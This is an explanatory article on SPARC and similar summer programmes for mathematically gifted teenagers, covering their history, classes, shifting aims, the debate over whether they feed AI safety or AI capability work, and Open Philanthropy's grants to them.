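# Summer programmes for gifted students as a route into AI safety, and their risks

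## What are these programmes, and why does AI safety recruit gifted students?

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free summer camp in California for about thirty teenagers who are unusually good at mathematics or science. It has run every year since 2012, and a few other programmes have followed its pattern. The 2026 camp ran from 22 July to 1 August at California State University East Bay, according to Borderless' *SPARC Summer Program*, a directory entry for applicants. Three of that year's students had already been to the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for school pupils.

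A student at SPARC might study topology or type theory, learn about markets from a former trader at the firm Jane Street, and take a class on the dangers of advanced AI. The teachers of the AI classes have worked at MATS and BlueDot, which train newcomers to AI safety. Other staff work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, or at the trading firm Hudson River Trading. Guest speakers come from the payments company Stripe, the hedge fund Citadel, and Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI models in the world. SPARC's organisers gave these details in a funding request, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund.

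AI is one of many subjects at the camp, and it is optional. In *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), SPARC's director, Yan Zhang, says that instructors talk a lot about doing good but do not push students into any movement. However, several of the camp's founders worked on AI and worried about where it was going, and some supporters of such camps have hoped from the beginning that a few students would grow up to work on AI safety.

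### The people and the vocabulary

AI safety is research, policy and other work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. People in the field worry most about catastrophes, including human extinction, and call these existential risks. Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its motive, so someone who makes a model better at mathematics in the hope that it will one day help safety researchers is still doing capability research.

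Two overlapping groups, effective altruism (EA) and the rationality community, supplied many of AI safety's first workers. EA is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and it also gave the field early funding. The rationality community, which first gathered around the internet forum LessWrong, studies how to reason better, and many of its members worry about AI. Some of them founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that ran reasoning workshops. CFAR was also SPARC's fiscal sponsor in its early years, meaning that the camp operated under CFAR's legal and financial structure.

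In *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!*, a LessWrong post encouraging readers to apply, a former participant wrote that people around CFAR had started SPARC to interest mathematics students in alignment and EA, and that its purpose had since broadened. In SPARC's early years, few people outside these circles took alignment seriously. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes existential risk from AI as "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists" and discusses its arrival in the mainstream, after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic drew 159 million views. Teenagers in 2026 can hardly avoid hearing that AI may be dangerous, but in 2012 a summer camp may well have been the first place where a gifted sixteen-year-old met an adult who worked on the question.

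### The case for recruiting

Field-building means bringing people into a field, training them and connecting them with each other. Funders, who also call it capacity-building, spend heavily on it. Asya Bergal works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In 2026 she wrote that her team had eleven people, a third of the funder's grant-making staff for AI, and that it had made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Only a very small share of the world's field-building money has ever gone to summer camps for schoolchildren, but the reasoning behind the larger programmes applies to the camps too.

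Its simplest form is the multiplier argument. A person can spend a little time on safety research, or can spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If the friend agrees, the recruiter has nearly doubled what she will achieve in her lifetime. The arithmetic is easy to write down. Let a full research career be worth 1, let *f* be the fraction of it that she gives up to recruiting, and let *n* be the number of equally productive people she brings in. The total is then

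1 − *f* + *n*,

which is more than 1 whenever *n* is greater than *f*. One year out of a forty-year career costs 0.025. By this reckoning a year of recruiting pays for itself if it has a better than one-in-forty chance of adding a single such colleague.

The weak point in the argument is *n*, which should count only people who would not have entered AI safety without the programme. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This effect is very hard to see for a camp that admits olympiad contestants, because many of them will do notable things whether or not they attend. Their later success tends to make the camp look more effective than it is, which is a selection effect. Bergal grants that the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and on how easily talented people can be persuaded.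 She thinks they are easy enough to persuade, since in her team's experience fairly ordinary programmes and events do change careers.

SPARC's founders explained the focus on talent to Davey by saying that AI is more likely to turn out safe and beneficial if the people working on it are more thoughtful, intelligent and broad-minded. Those who run the field's training schemes for adults act on a more specific version of this belief. Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a lower rate than Ivy League universities, and many still leave places unfilled. Their organisers evidently think the field is short of exceptional people. Mathematics olympiads offer a ready-made way to find such people at sixteen.

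Recruiting students this young is harder to justify, because it takes longer for them to start contributing. A sixteen-year-old who attended a programme in 2026 will probably finish a first degree around 2032. Whether that is soon enough depends on AI timelines, which are estimates of how many years remain until AI can do most human work.

### From school to a job

A typical route into AI safety has four stages. While still at school, a teenager comes across the ideas through books, websites, friends or a summer camp. At university, the student joins a group that reads and argues about AI risk. The student then does a research fellowship. MATS is among the best known, and its fellows spend some months on a project under an established researcher. The last stage is a job at a non-profit, a university, a government institute or an AI company.

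Bergal collected eight accounts of how people entered the field, and Adam's follows the later stages closely. He had thought from an early age that a superintelligent machine would be frightening, but assumed that nobody would build one in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety team, and made most of his close friends there. At a team retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley. He applied to MATS, did his fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his degree and stayed on. Marius took a longer route, which began when someone gave him Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. To prepare, he completed a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning. He left the doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive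 behaviour.

Five of the eight had come across either the danger from AI or effective altruism before university. None of the summaries mentions attending a summer camp while at school, though one man later taught at the Atlas Fellowship, another of the programmes for teenagers. The sample is tiny, and a funder of field-building picked it to show field-building at its best, but it does suggest that people can become interested early without attending a camp. Ryan, who now helps to lead MATS, read LessWrong in high school but did nothing about it for years. A student group during his doctorate, and then courses and workshops full of people already doing the work, moved him to act. A camp provides that kind of personal contact several years earlier.

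A larger survey points the same way. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. A quarter named a university group. The European camp ESPR, which SPARC inspired, got seven mentions and the Atlas Fellowship six, about 2% each. SPARC is not on the list of commonly named influences, which goes down to items with five mentions. One should not read too much into the gap, because a camp takes a few dozen students a year while university groups take far more, and even MATS, then quite new, had only six mentions. Still, this evidence suggests that few people enter the field through a school camp.

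### A small field beside large companies

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 400. These rough numbers come from adding up estimated staff at organisations known for safety work, so they leave out many academics who do the same research under another name. The total includes ten people from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which has closer to eighteen, and twenty-five from a Cambridge institute where perhaps only a quarter of the staff work on the risks of very advanced AI.

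The companies that build the most powerful models are far bigger than the AI safety field and are growing much faster. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). On average, it added more than 200 people a month, or the equivalent of the entire 2025 safety field about every five months. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had some 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). Together, the two companies' latest headcounts are about nine times the safety field's.

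The ratio exaggerates the imbalance in research, since many of those thousands work in sales, customer support or business operations. It also counts the companies' own safety researchers on the wrong side. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, judged that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

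That percentage is also only a rough guide. Olson's tally appears to include around 200 safety staff at OpenAI, while the count of 1,100 for the whole field includes only 25 there. The two counts were made within about six months of each other, so hiring can hardly explain an eightfold difference. The difference depends on whether "safety" means only alignment research or also includes the people who write usage policies and stop users from generating abuse. On any of these definitions, the field is small enough for a few dozen able recruits to make a visible difference, which is a large part of the appeal of recruiting.

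The AI safety field is also small compared with the number of people it trains. Research fellowships were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the number who held full-time safety jobs in 2025. Unless safety organisations have expanded very quickly, many fellows will have to find work elsewhere, and AI companies are hiring. Gabe, another of Bergal's eight, led Harvard's student safety team and worked with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, before several people persuaded him to join OpenAI.

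The dispute over the summer camps starts from the closeness between alignment and capability research. The camps look for mathematical talent and curiosity, and try to add ambition, useful friends and what SPARC's organisers call agency, the habit of acting on one's own plans without waiting for permission. Zhang told Davey in 2018 that the aim was to make students "more powerful individuals who can bring positive change to the world". A good alignment researcher needs all of these qualities, but so does a good capability researcher or the founder of an AI company. Supporters expect that students who learn the arguments about risk early will, on the whole, use their abilities more carefully. Critics fear that the camps give talent, confidence and contacts to people who will speed up the technology that worried the founders. Bergal, who is firmly on the supporters' side, lists "empowering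 individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse" among the ways field-building can do harm, but judges that the good has probably outweighed the harm by a wide margin.

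## What happens at SPARC, and how has it changed?

SPARC grew out of the Singularity Institute's search for young mathematicians. In 2012 the institute, a small Californian non-profit that soon renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that making a superintelligent AI safe would take new mathematics. *Send copies of Global Catastrophic Risks to lists of bright young students*, a LessWrong post in a series on how to buy reductions in AI risk, suggested finding recruits through a summer programme on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It argued that young people are more open to radical ideas and have not yet settled into careers. A reader asked why a new camp should work better than Ross and PROMYS, two established American mathematics camps. The reply was that those camps teach different things and do not bring students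 into contact with the people around the institute.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang founded the camp. Christiano finished a mathematics degree at MIT in 2012, according to MIT ESP's *ESP Biography*, and went on to a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. Steinhardt was doing a doctorate in AI at Stanford, and Zhang was doing his in mathematics at MIT. Critch's *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* describes all three as former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008, and she and Critch were among the founders of CFAR, which had taken its name a month before the first camp.

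The founders ran SPARC in their spare time. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked at the camp in 2016, it had no full-time staff, and only Salamon, of the five founders, was paid for working on it. She was by then CFAR's executive director. Critch was a research fellow at MIRI, Zhang was a visiting assistant professor at Berkeley, and Christiano and Steinhardt were still finishing their doctorates. Christiano also managed the programme, and Steinhardt looked for corporate sponsors. As of 2026, Zhang directs the camp and teaches mathematics at San José State University.

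SPARC began in 2012, as its organisers and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, both say. Critch, preparing for the 2013 camp, called SPARC 2012 "the first running of the camp". It took place at UC Berkeley from 6 to 13 August 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and three more camps followed before Open Philanthropy's grant. Open Philanthropy wrote in May 2016 that SPARC had existed for three years, which seems to point to a 2013 start, but it may have meant only that three full years had passed since the first camp.

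The first camp lasted eight days. Those from 2013 to 2018 lasted twelve or thirteen, and those in 2019, 2024 and 2026 lasted ten or eleven. SPARC is now closer to a week and a half long, though people still often call it a two-week programme.

### Who gets in

In its early years, SPARC chose students largely for their success in mathematics competitions. In 2012 the organisers posted invitations to students they wanted, and Critch described the 2013 camp as being for students with top national rankings. Open Philanthropy observed in 2016 that many of those selected had scored highly among American entrants in national or international contests.

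Olympiads are an easy way to find rare ability, since contestants have to solve hard, unfamiliar problems alone in limited time. But they don't show whether a student is curious about anything else. Zhang told Davey in 2018 that he and his colleagues had also tried admitting some excellent writers and original thinkers, and that these students had consistently done well because they "bring something that the Math Olympiad kids don't have". Still, most of the thirty to thirty-five students in a typical year had won mathematics or computing olympiads.

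For the 2026 camp, SPARC asked for no school grades, test scores or letters of recommendation, according to Borderless. Applicants answered written questions of SPARC's own, and the organisers interviewed some of them briefly. They were looking for students who are curious and determined to get answers, or who reflect on themselves, or who are good at simplifying hard problems. An application like this rewards people who can write well about their own thinking, which an olympiad paper does not test. Medals can still help, because the organisers invite applicants to describe awards as well as projects, but few of that year's students had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. (Each country sends at most six contestants a year, so the others may well have done brilliantly in lesser competitions.)

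Students from any country may apply. Most of those admitted are in at least eleventh grade (age sixteen or seventeen in the US), and first-year university students are also eligible.

### How the days are spent

SPARC's *Student life* gives a sample timetable with three seminars between 9 am and lunch, then electives, activities and free time, and a guest speaker at 7 pm. There are also two rest days, when students and staff organise their own outings and activities. Classes have six to eight students, so four or five must run at once, and most consist largely of discussion.

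SPARC deliberately keeps class time short. In *SPARC*, a set of slides about the camp, Christiano (2017) counted thirty hours of class over twelve days, or two and a half hours a day. The founders told Davey that conversations after class often affect students more than the classes do, so they put group discussions and one-to-one meetings into the schedule. In 2017 they made half of the classes optional at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former participant who had joined the staff, and the rooms stayed full.

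The instructors had only a loose plan for the curriculum at first. They built courses from what they wished they had known in high school and some material from CFAR's workshops. They later became more systematic. Critch explains in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising* that they tried out most lectures on volunteers and took only the best ones to the camp.

### Estimation and calibration

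One of the most characteristic skills SPARC teaches is making a sensible guess and knowing how far to trust it. For example, there are about 340 million Americans, and if each gets a haircut about every sixty days, they get 340 million divided by 60, or between five and six million, haircuts a day. Physicists call this a Fermi estimate, after Enrico Fermi, who was famous for them. The figure may be wrong by a factor of two but is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the only thing anyone might need to look up is the population.

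Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A student who says she is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about seventy are correct, and overconfident if only fifty are. She can also test her estimates by giving ranges for many quantities, such as two million to fifteen million for the number of haircuts. If she is 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Beginners usually make their ranges too narrow.

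SPARC practises this in a contest called the Fermithon, in which students compete at estimation. The organisers' funding request on Manifund gives better calibration as its purpose. A related class covers superforecasting, the methods of people who are unusually good at predicting events. Forecasters often mark each other's predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A low score is good. Someone who really believes that the event has probability *q* can expect a score of

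*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Bluster and false modesty both make the expected score worse, so the best strategy is to report exactly what one believes.

Chen attended SPARC in 2013 and 2014 and returned as a counsellor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he says he learned at the camp to tell the difference between being 90% and 70% confident. He also began to apply expected value to everyday choices, reasoning that a new activity is often worth trying even if it will probably come to nothing, because the possible loss is fixed and usually small while the possible benefit is large.

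### Other classes

Several classes apply mathematics to messy questions. One covers causal inference, the study of whether one thing causes another or merely goes along with it. "Statistical street fighting" teaches students to test dubious claims with simple arithmetic. The markets class also belongs in this group, because traders have to put numbers on their uncertainty and lose money when those numbers are wrong. Some of the teaching is at university level. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) lists a SPARC course on inference in graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

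Other classes involve hardly any mathematics. Chen took one on posture and one on "aversion factoring", in which students identify the separate causes of their reluctance to do something and deal with them one at a time. A student who never exercises might find that he doesn't mind running but hates running in the cold. In a class on widening one's comfort zone, Chen learned to climb trees. More recent students have practised improvised comedy, negotiation and "noticing", an exercise in paying attention to one's surroundings.

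Zhang justifies this with an idea from economics. He asks what additional knowledge would help these students most, and for teenagers who have already won olympiads, it is rarely more mathematics. He thinks many of them have weak social skills and struggle to argue productively. Albert Ni, an engineer at Dropbox, once gave them a talk on the mistakes that "math people" tend to make later in life.

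Chen estimated that perhaps a quarter of the life skills he regularly used came from SPARC. He was clearly enthusiastic and was trying to persuade others to apply, but he said that many of the social skills never stuck with him, and he thought students mostly take away whatever already matters to them. He also thought very highly of the people he met there. SPARC gave him a group of friends who thought it was cool to examine how to live, just as mathematics contests had given him friends who thought it was cool to work on hard problems.

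### AI in the classroom

The early camps taught little about AI. In Critch's plan for 2013, basic machine learning is one of several mathematical tools for thinking about very large decisions, along with ways to judge public policies and charities. Chen's long list of what he learned between 2013 and 2015 does not include AI.

MIRI likewise reported that SPARC did not teach research on the technical problems of getting good outcomes from very capable AI, although it did teach students about effective altruism and bring them into contact with the institute's social circles. Two MIRI researchers were among the camp's founders, and by 2014 the institute's main goal was to help create a field of such research, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

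The AI teaching grew soon afterwards. Christiano noted in his slides that the camp had added explicit discussion of the effects and ethics of AI "this year", probably the summer of 2016. Over that summer and the next, SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Davey names six of them. Three were about what AI might do to the world, or how to do good in it. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and Michael Webb taught a class on long-term thinking about AI and automation. The other three covered general techniques for building AI. Steinhardt taught classes on machine learning and on TensorFlow, a software library for building AI models, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught one on optimisation, the mathematics by which such models learn.

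By 2026 the organisers were describing this part of the curriculum as "AI literacy (more safety oriented)", and they had teachers who had trained adults for the field. Many students now also arrive interested in policy, consciousness or mechanistic interpretability (trying to work out what an AI model is doing by studying the computations inside it), a subject hardly any sixteen-year-old could have asked for a class on in 2012.

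### Agency

SPARC's organisers count agency among the main skills they teach, and people in the rationality community call someone who has it "agenty". A former participant wrote in *SPARC Applications Are Now Live!* that teenagers learn this mainly by example. They may know in theory that agenty people exist and that they could be like them, but it does not feel real until they meet some.

The camp therefore encourages students to run their own activities and projects, some of them just for fun. One group wrote software for a real-life version of a chase game from Minecraft. Another found the materials for what the organisers describe as the largest origami dragon in the world, and a third built a zip line to carry food between two buildings. After the summer, SPARC has helped alumni run mathematics competitions at their colleges and set up retreats for programmers and writers. It has also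 helped foreign and poorer alumni apply to American universities.

The organisers think that a student who has finished a small project of her own will have the confidence to try a larger one. They may well be right, but SPARC also selects students for drive, and thirty such teenagers with free afternoons and materials would probably build something anyway.

### Changing aims

From the start, the camp's founders and friends have described its purpose in different ways. In 2012 Critch described an educational aim. Mathematically gifted young people, he wrote, often compartmentalise their analytical skills and never gain the confidence to use them on their own lives or on the world. He considered this a serious loss because of scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about a disaster whether it strikes thousands of people or millions. Only deliberate reasoning corrects for this,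 so he wanted the people who reason best to care about humanity's largest problems. His example of such a problem is AI safety, but the argument applies equally well to pandemics or climate change. The LessWrong post about recruiting mathematicians, by contrast, presented SPARC as a way to reduce the risk from AI, which is closer to the former participant's account of how the camp began.

AI is most prominent in Steinhardt's 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, which was then giving out its first grants for AI safety. The text survives in a later reposting, Future of Life Institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023). Steinhardt argued that AI's effect on society depends on the "sociological state" of AI research as well as its technical state, so someone had to make sure that the next generation of AI researchers would be thoughtful, intelligent and concerned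 about safety. He proposed a summer programme for extraordinarily gifted high-school students, such as olympiad competitors. It would emphasise AI, correcting cognitive biases, and choosing a career that does a lot of good, with AI safety research "as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, and two would focus on AI's impact on society.

This argument differs from the multiplier argument for field-building, which is based on the number of people who join AI safety. Steinhardt wanted to improve AI researchers in general, including those who would never work on safety. Christiano reasoned the same way in his slides, writing that SPARC could identify students with a significant chance of becoming top researchers. If a former student joins a company to build more powerful models and takes the dangers seriously, she may be a success by Steinhardt's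 argument, but someone who hoped the camp would supply alignment researchers would have to count her as a loss, and perhaps as a harm.

Three years later, Zhang described a still broader aim. He told Davey that SPARC's official position was to make students future leaders in their communities, "whether it's AI, academia, medicine, or law". He hoped that people who met at the camp would later become allies across these fields. He thought it healthier to expose students to good ideas than to press them to join EA, and instructors did not steer them towards AI either.

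AI then disappeared from the camp's short descriptions of itself. SPARC (2021) offered to help talented high-school students develop quantitative skills and apply them to themselves and the world. SPARC's 2024 home page used nearly the same words and did not mention AI. The 2026 home page, *Quantitative rigor meets personal growth*, does not mention it either. The stated aim is still to develop quantitative skills and "apply them to the world".

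Much of the difference between these statements comes from their audiences. Steinhardt was writing to a funder of AI safety research, while the home page is for teenagers and their parents. The organisers' 2026 funding request, addressed to donors who often care about AI, mentions AI safety twice. The timetable does not fit well with a gradual shift from an AI safety camp to a general one, since AI classes multiplied after the early years and SPARC still teaches AI safety in 2026. Chen added a note to his account in March 2018, warning that SPARC had "changed direction substantially" since 2015. He did not say how, and his own views had changed too, but the date fits the growth in AI teaching.

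The funder's hopes also shifted a little. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was especially interested in whether SPARC would make students more aware of EA and its concerns, including the risks from advanced AI. When it renewed its support in 2018, it repeated the hope without naming AI. In its *Center for Applied Rationality SPARC 2022*, it hoped students might pursue ideas related to EA and to reducing global catastrophic risks.

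### No research training and no pledge

Nobody leaves SPARC qualified to do alignment research. A student may take several classes on AI safety, but the programme lasts only about a week and a half and has to fit in everything else too. The published programme includes no research project like those that MATS fellows do. A very able student could leave with a good idea of the problem and a few people to contact, but would still need years of study.

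The published conditions for 2026 also don't require applicants to plan to work on AI or to promise anything about their careers. This fits Zhang's account of a camp that does not push. The camp can still influence what students choose, and its founders plainly hoped it would. Steinhardt's proposal listed career choice as one of three things to emphasise. The influence comes through the people students meet. For ten days a sixteen-year-old eats and argues with adults who have built their lives around AI, finance or doing good, and some of them may answer her emails for years afterwards.

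The same circle used other programmes to hire researchers. CFAR ran a three-week summer fellowship for MIRI that ended in July 2015, a week before that year's SPARC. Open Philanthropy understood that the fellowship had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. From 2018, CFAR and MIRI also held workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, where participants discussed the technical problems and possible directions for research.

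## Which programmes followed SPARC, and who has paid for them?

The first programme modelled on SPARC was EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot that CFAR planned for the summer of 2016, with ten instructors and roughly twenty mathematically gifted high-school students. It became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), which still runs every year, and its team has since started several other camps. The Atlas Fellowship, an American programme with far more money, opened in 2022 and closed the next year. Two smaller organisations, Non-Trivial and Leaf, also run programmes for teenagers.

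Open Philanthropy paid for most of the camps until 2024, when it stopped supporting both SPARC and ESPR's parent organisation. It has never publicly explained why.

### ESPR and the other FABRIC camps

EuroSPARC changed its name to ESPR in 2017 and met in Britain that year and the next. In 2019 Jan Kulveit became its director and moved its operations from CFAR to a new organisation in Czechia. The team began running several camps a year in 2022, when it had more money, and in 2023 brought them together under FABRIC, a non-profit based in Prague.

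ESPR is open to students aged sixteen to nineteen from any country. About thirty students spend ten days with a dozen staff in a sixteenth-century country house in Somerset, England. Teaching, food and lodging are free, and there are scholarships for travel. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, the sessions cover information theory, cryptography, game theory, communication, judgment under uncertainty and AI. As at SPARC, students also run their own events. One group persuaded the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram to give an online talk, and others have taught Go or tried to learn a language quickly.

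AI is a visible but minor part of ESPR's advertising. The 2026 front page lists "AI evaluation" (testing what AI models can do and how they behave) between mathematical logic and argumentation. *Ages 16-21 Apply to PAIR and ESPR*, FABRIC's 2025 call for applicants, described ESPR as a camp on "Everything, including AI and Reasoning".

FABRIC's other summer camp is the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). The team first ran it in 2023 as an experimental version of ESPR, liked the result and held it for the fourth time in August 2026. It has the same length, size and venue as ESPR, and is also free. The students are slightly older, mostly sixteen to twenty, with a few places for those aged twenty-one. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, applicants should have basic programming skills, such as being able to write a binary search from scratch, but a motivated applicant can learn enough in a few days.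 Students have a few classes each morning and spend the rest of the day on projects and activities.

PAIR teaches how current AI systems work alongside mathematical theories of the human mind, and compares the two. Information theory gives them a common language. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the word that does come next, its surprise is

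−log₂ *p* bits,

which is one bit for a probability of one half and three bits for one in eight. Training changes the model's internal numbers so as to reduce its average surprise, or loss. One PAIR class is on loss landscapes, which show how the loss rises and falls as those numbers change. Another is on predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience on which the brain also works by guessing its next input and correcting itself when the guess is wrong.

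Safety is a smaller part of PAIR's course. PAIR's *Curriculum* lists "some of the ethical and safety aspects" of relations between AI and humans after a much longer list of technical subjects. The organisers hope that alumni will be able to follow current AI research and develop their own research ideas. This brings PAIR closer to research training than SPARC or ESPR, though the organisers do not say what the research should be for.

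FABRIC also ran the Asian Spring Programme on Rationality (ASPR) for sixteen- to nineteen-year-olds in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in February 2024 and February 2025. FABRIC and SPARC jointly ran the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP) for the same ages in Oxford in March 2024, and it is meant to alternate between Europe and the United States. FABRIC listed four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and only ESPR and PAIR for 2026. The decline followed the loss of its main funder, which may well explain it, but FABRIC has given no reason.

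After a decade of camps, FABRIC's alumni community has fewer than 400 people, and the vast majority are still at university or younger.

### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship's launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), promised a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme to about a hundred students aged fourteen to nineteen, from anywhere in the world. Anyone who told a successful applicant about the programme could earn $500. The three founders, who included Jonas Vollmer and Ashley Lin, believed that a shortage of talent was holding up work on many of the world's problems. Much of that talent, they wrote, was stuck in high school, "rowing to get into Harvard" or putting effort into other ways of looking clever. They hoped that students who no longer had to worry about money or prestige would start working on something that mattered.

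Atlas ran five eleven-day programmes in 2022, for 111 fellows from eighteen countries. The teaching resembled SPARC's, with classes on reasoning, markets, agency and mathematical modelling. Atlas was fairly open about AI. Its website named the risks from advanced AI among the global challenges that fellows would discuss, and promised a special focus on AI. In 2023 the electives included machine learning and the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), alongside climate change and ending poverty. One advertised question for discussion was when a language model would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. (The answer turned out to be 2025.)

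After the summer, fellows could get help applying to leading American and British universities, and could work together on eight-week projects. They could also apply to a fund that made quick grants and invested in their start-ups.

A hundred scholarships of $50,000 cost $5 million, not counting venues and travel. Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $5 million in March 2022, and according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, the FTX Future Fund gave another $5 million. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022 and $2 million in 2023. Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 for its second year.

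Atlas announced in November 2023 that it would run no more programmes. Vollmer gave three reasons in a letter, Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023). He had wanted to reach hundreds of students a year but was no longer likely to get the money for it. The programme had helped exceptional young people to pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves, because AI was advancing so fast. The letter included no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far the results fell short. But Vollmer could have cited only the lack of money, as people who close a programme for that reason usually prefer to do.

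### Non-Trivial and Leaf

Non-Trivial works online with students aged fourteen to nineteen, so it can reach teenagers who are too young for ESPR or cannot travel. Students take a four-week course in research skills, which leads into an eight-week summer fellowship. With a mentor's help, each fellow starts a project in research, policy or business that is meant to do a great deal of good.

It is also the most explicit of these programmes about its purpose, at least when it addresses adults. In *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, a staff recruitment notice, the organisation said it wanted to build a community to tackle the most urgent problems, which it took to be "existential risks like advanced AI". The description for students, in *Online incubator with mentorship*, refers only to "high-impact global problems".

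Non-Trivial has since become part of Leaf, another organisation for talented and altruistic teenagers, though the two still run separate programmes. Leaf charges tuition on a sliding scale, and *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, an appeal to donors, cites growing contributions from parents as one reason Leaf is ready to expand. The residential camps have never charged, which lets them admit any student they want but leaves them dependent on donors.

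### Nine years of grants

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to SPARC in 2016 and its last known grant to FABRIC in 2024. The table gives the main awards to the residential programmes. Open Philanthropy uses the term "exit grant" in *SPARC — General Support* (2024) and *FABRIC — General Support (2024)* (2024). The month of FABRIC's exit grant comes from Longterm Wiki's grant database entry, *Grant to FABRIC*.

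| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | SPARC | Future of Life Institute | about $90,000 | three years |
| 2016 | SPARC | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | two years |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC | Open Philanthropy | $120,000 | pilot camp |
| 2017 | ESPR | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | two years |
| 2018 | SPARC | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | two years |
| 2019 | ESPR | Open Philanthropy | $510,000 | two years |
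| March 2022 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $5,000,000 | camp and scholarships |
| 2022 | Atlas | FTX Future Fund | $5,000,000 | not known |
| 2022 | ESPR | Open Philanthropy | $4,715,000 | general support, including a residency for alumni in London |
| August 2022 | SPARC | Open Philanthropy | $700,000 | two years |
| December 2022 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $1,800,000 | general support |
| 2023 | Atlas | Open Philanthropy | $2,000,000 | general support |
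| 2023 or 2024 | FABRIC | Open Philanthropy | $1,436,000 | two years |
| early 2024 | FABRIC | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | two years, for free camps |
| August 2024 | SPARC | Open Philanthropy | $180,000 | exit grant |
| November 2024 | FABRIC | Open Philanthropy | $582,000 | exit grant, about one year's costs |

Open Philanthropy awarded these programmes about $18.7 million in total, nearly two-thirds of it in 2022. SPARC, the oldest of them, received $1.7 million over eight years, while Atlas received five times as much in less than two. These are the amounts awarded, and Atlas may not have spent all of its money before it closed. The total is small for field-building. Bergal's team gave away about eight times as much in 2025 alone.

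### Why Open Philanthropy began

When Open Philanthropy first supported SPARC in 2016, it had little evidence that the camp worked, because SPARC was only a few years old and its students were still young. The funder relied on its high opinion of several instructors, the students' obvious talent, and conversations with people who knew the camp. It reasoned that a stronger SPARC might interest some of the most mathematically talented young people in the country in effective altruism, and so in the causes that Open Philanthropy supported.

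Open Philanthropy also wanted to free up the instructors' time. It thought that several of the volunteers who handled SPARC's logistics had more important things to do. Its grant covered half the cost of a full-time logistics manager, and CFAR was to pay the other half. SPARC had cost about $90,000 in 2015.

Open Philanthropy's main worry was that CFAR would manage the new employee, because it had "some reservations about CFAR's management capabilities". In explaining a larger grant to CFAR that year, which included the money for EuroSPARC, Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected. It made the grant anyway because CFAR shared its goals and seemed to have had some success in drawing talented people towards work on AI risk, and because EuroSPARC would probably not have taken place without the money.

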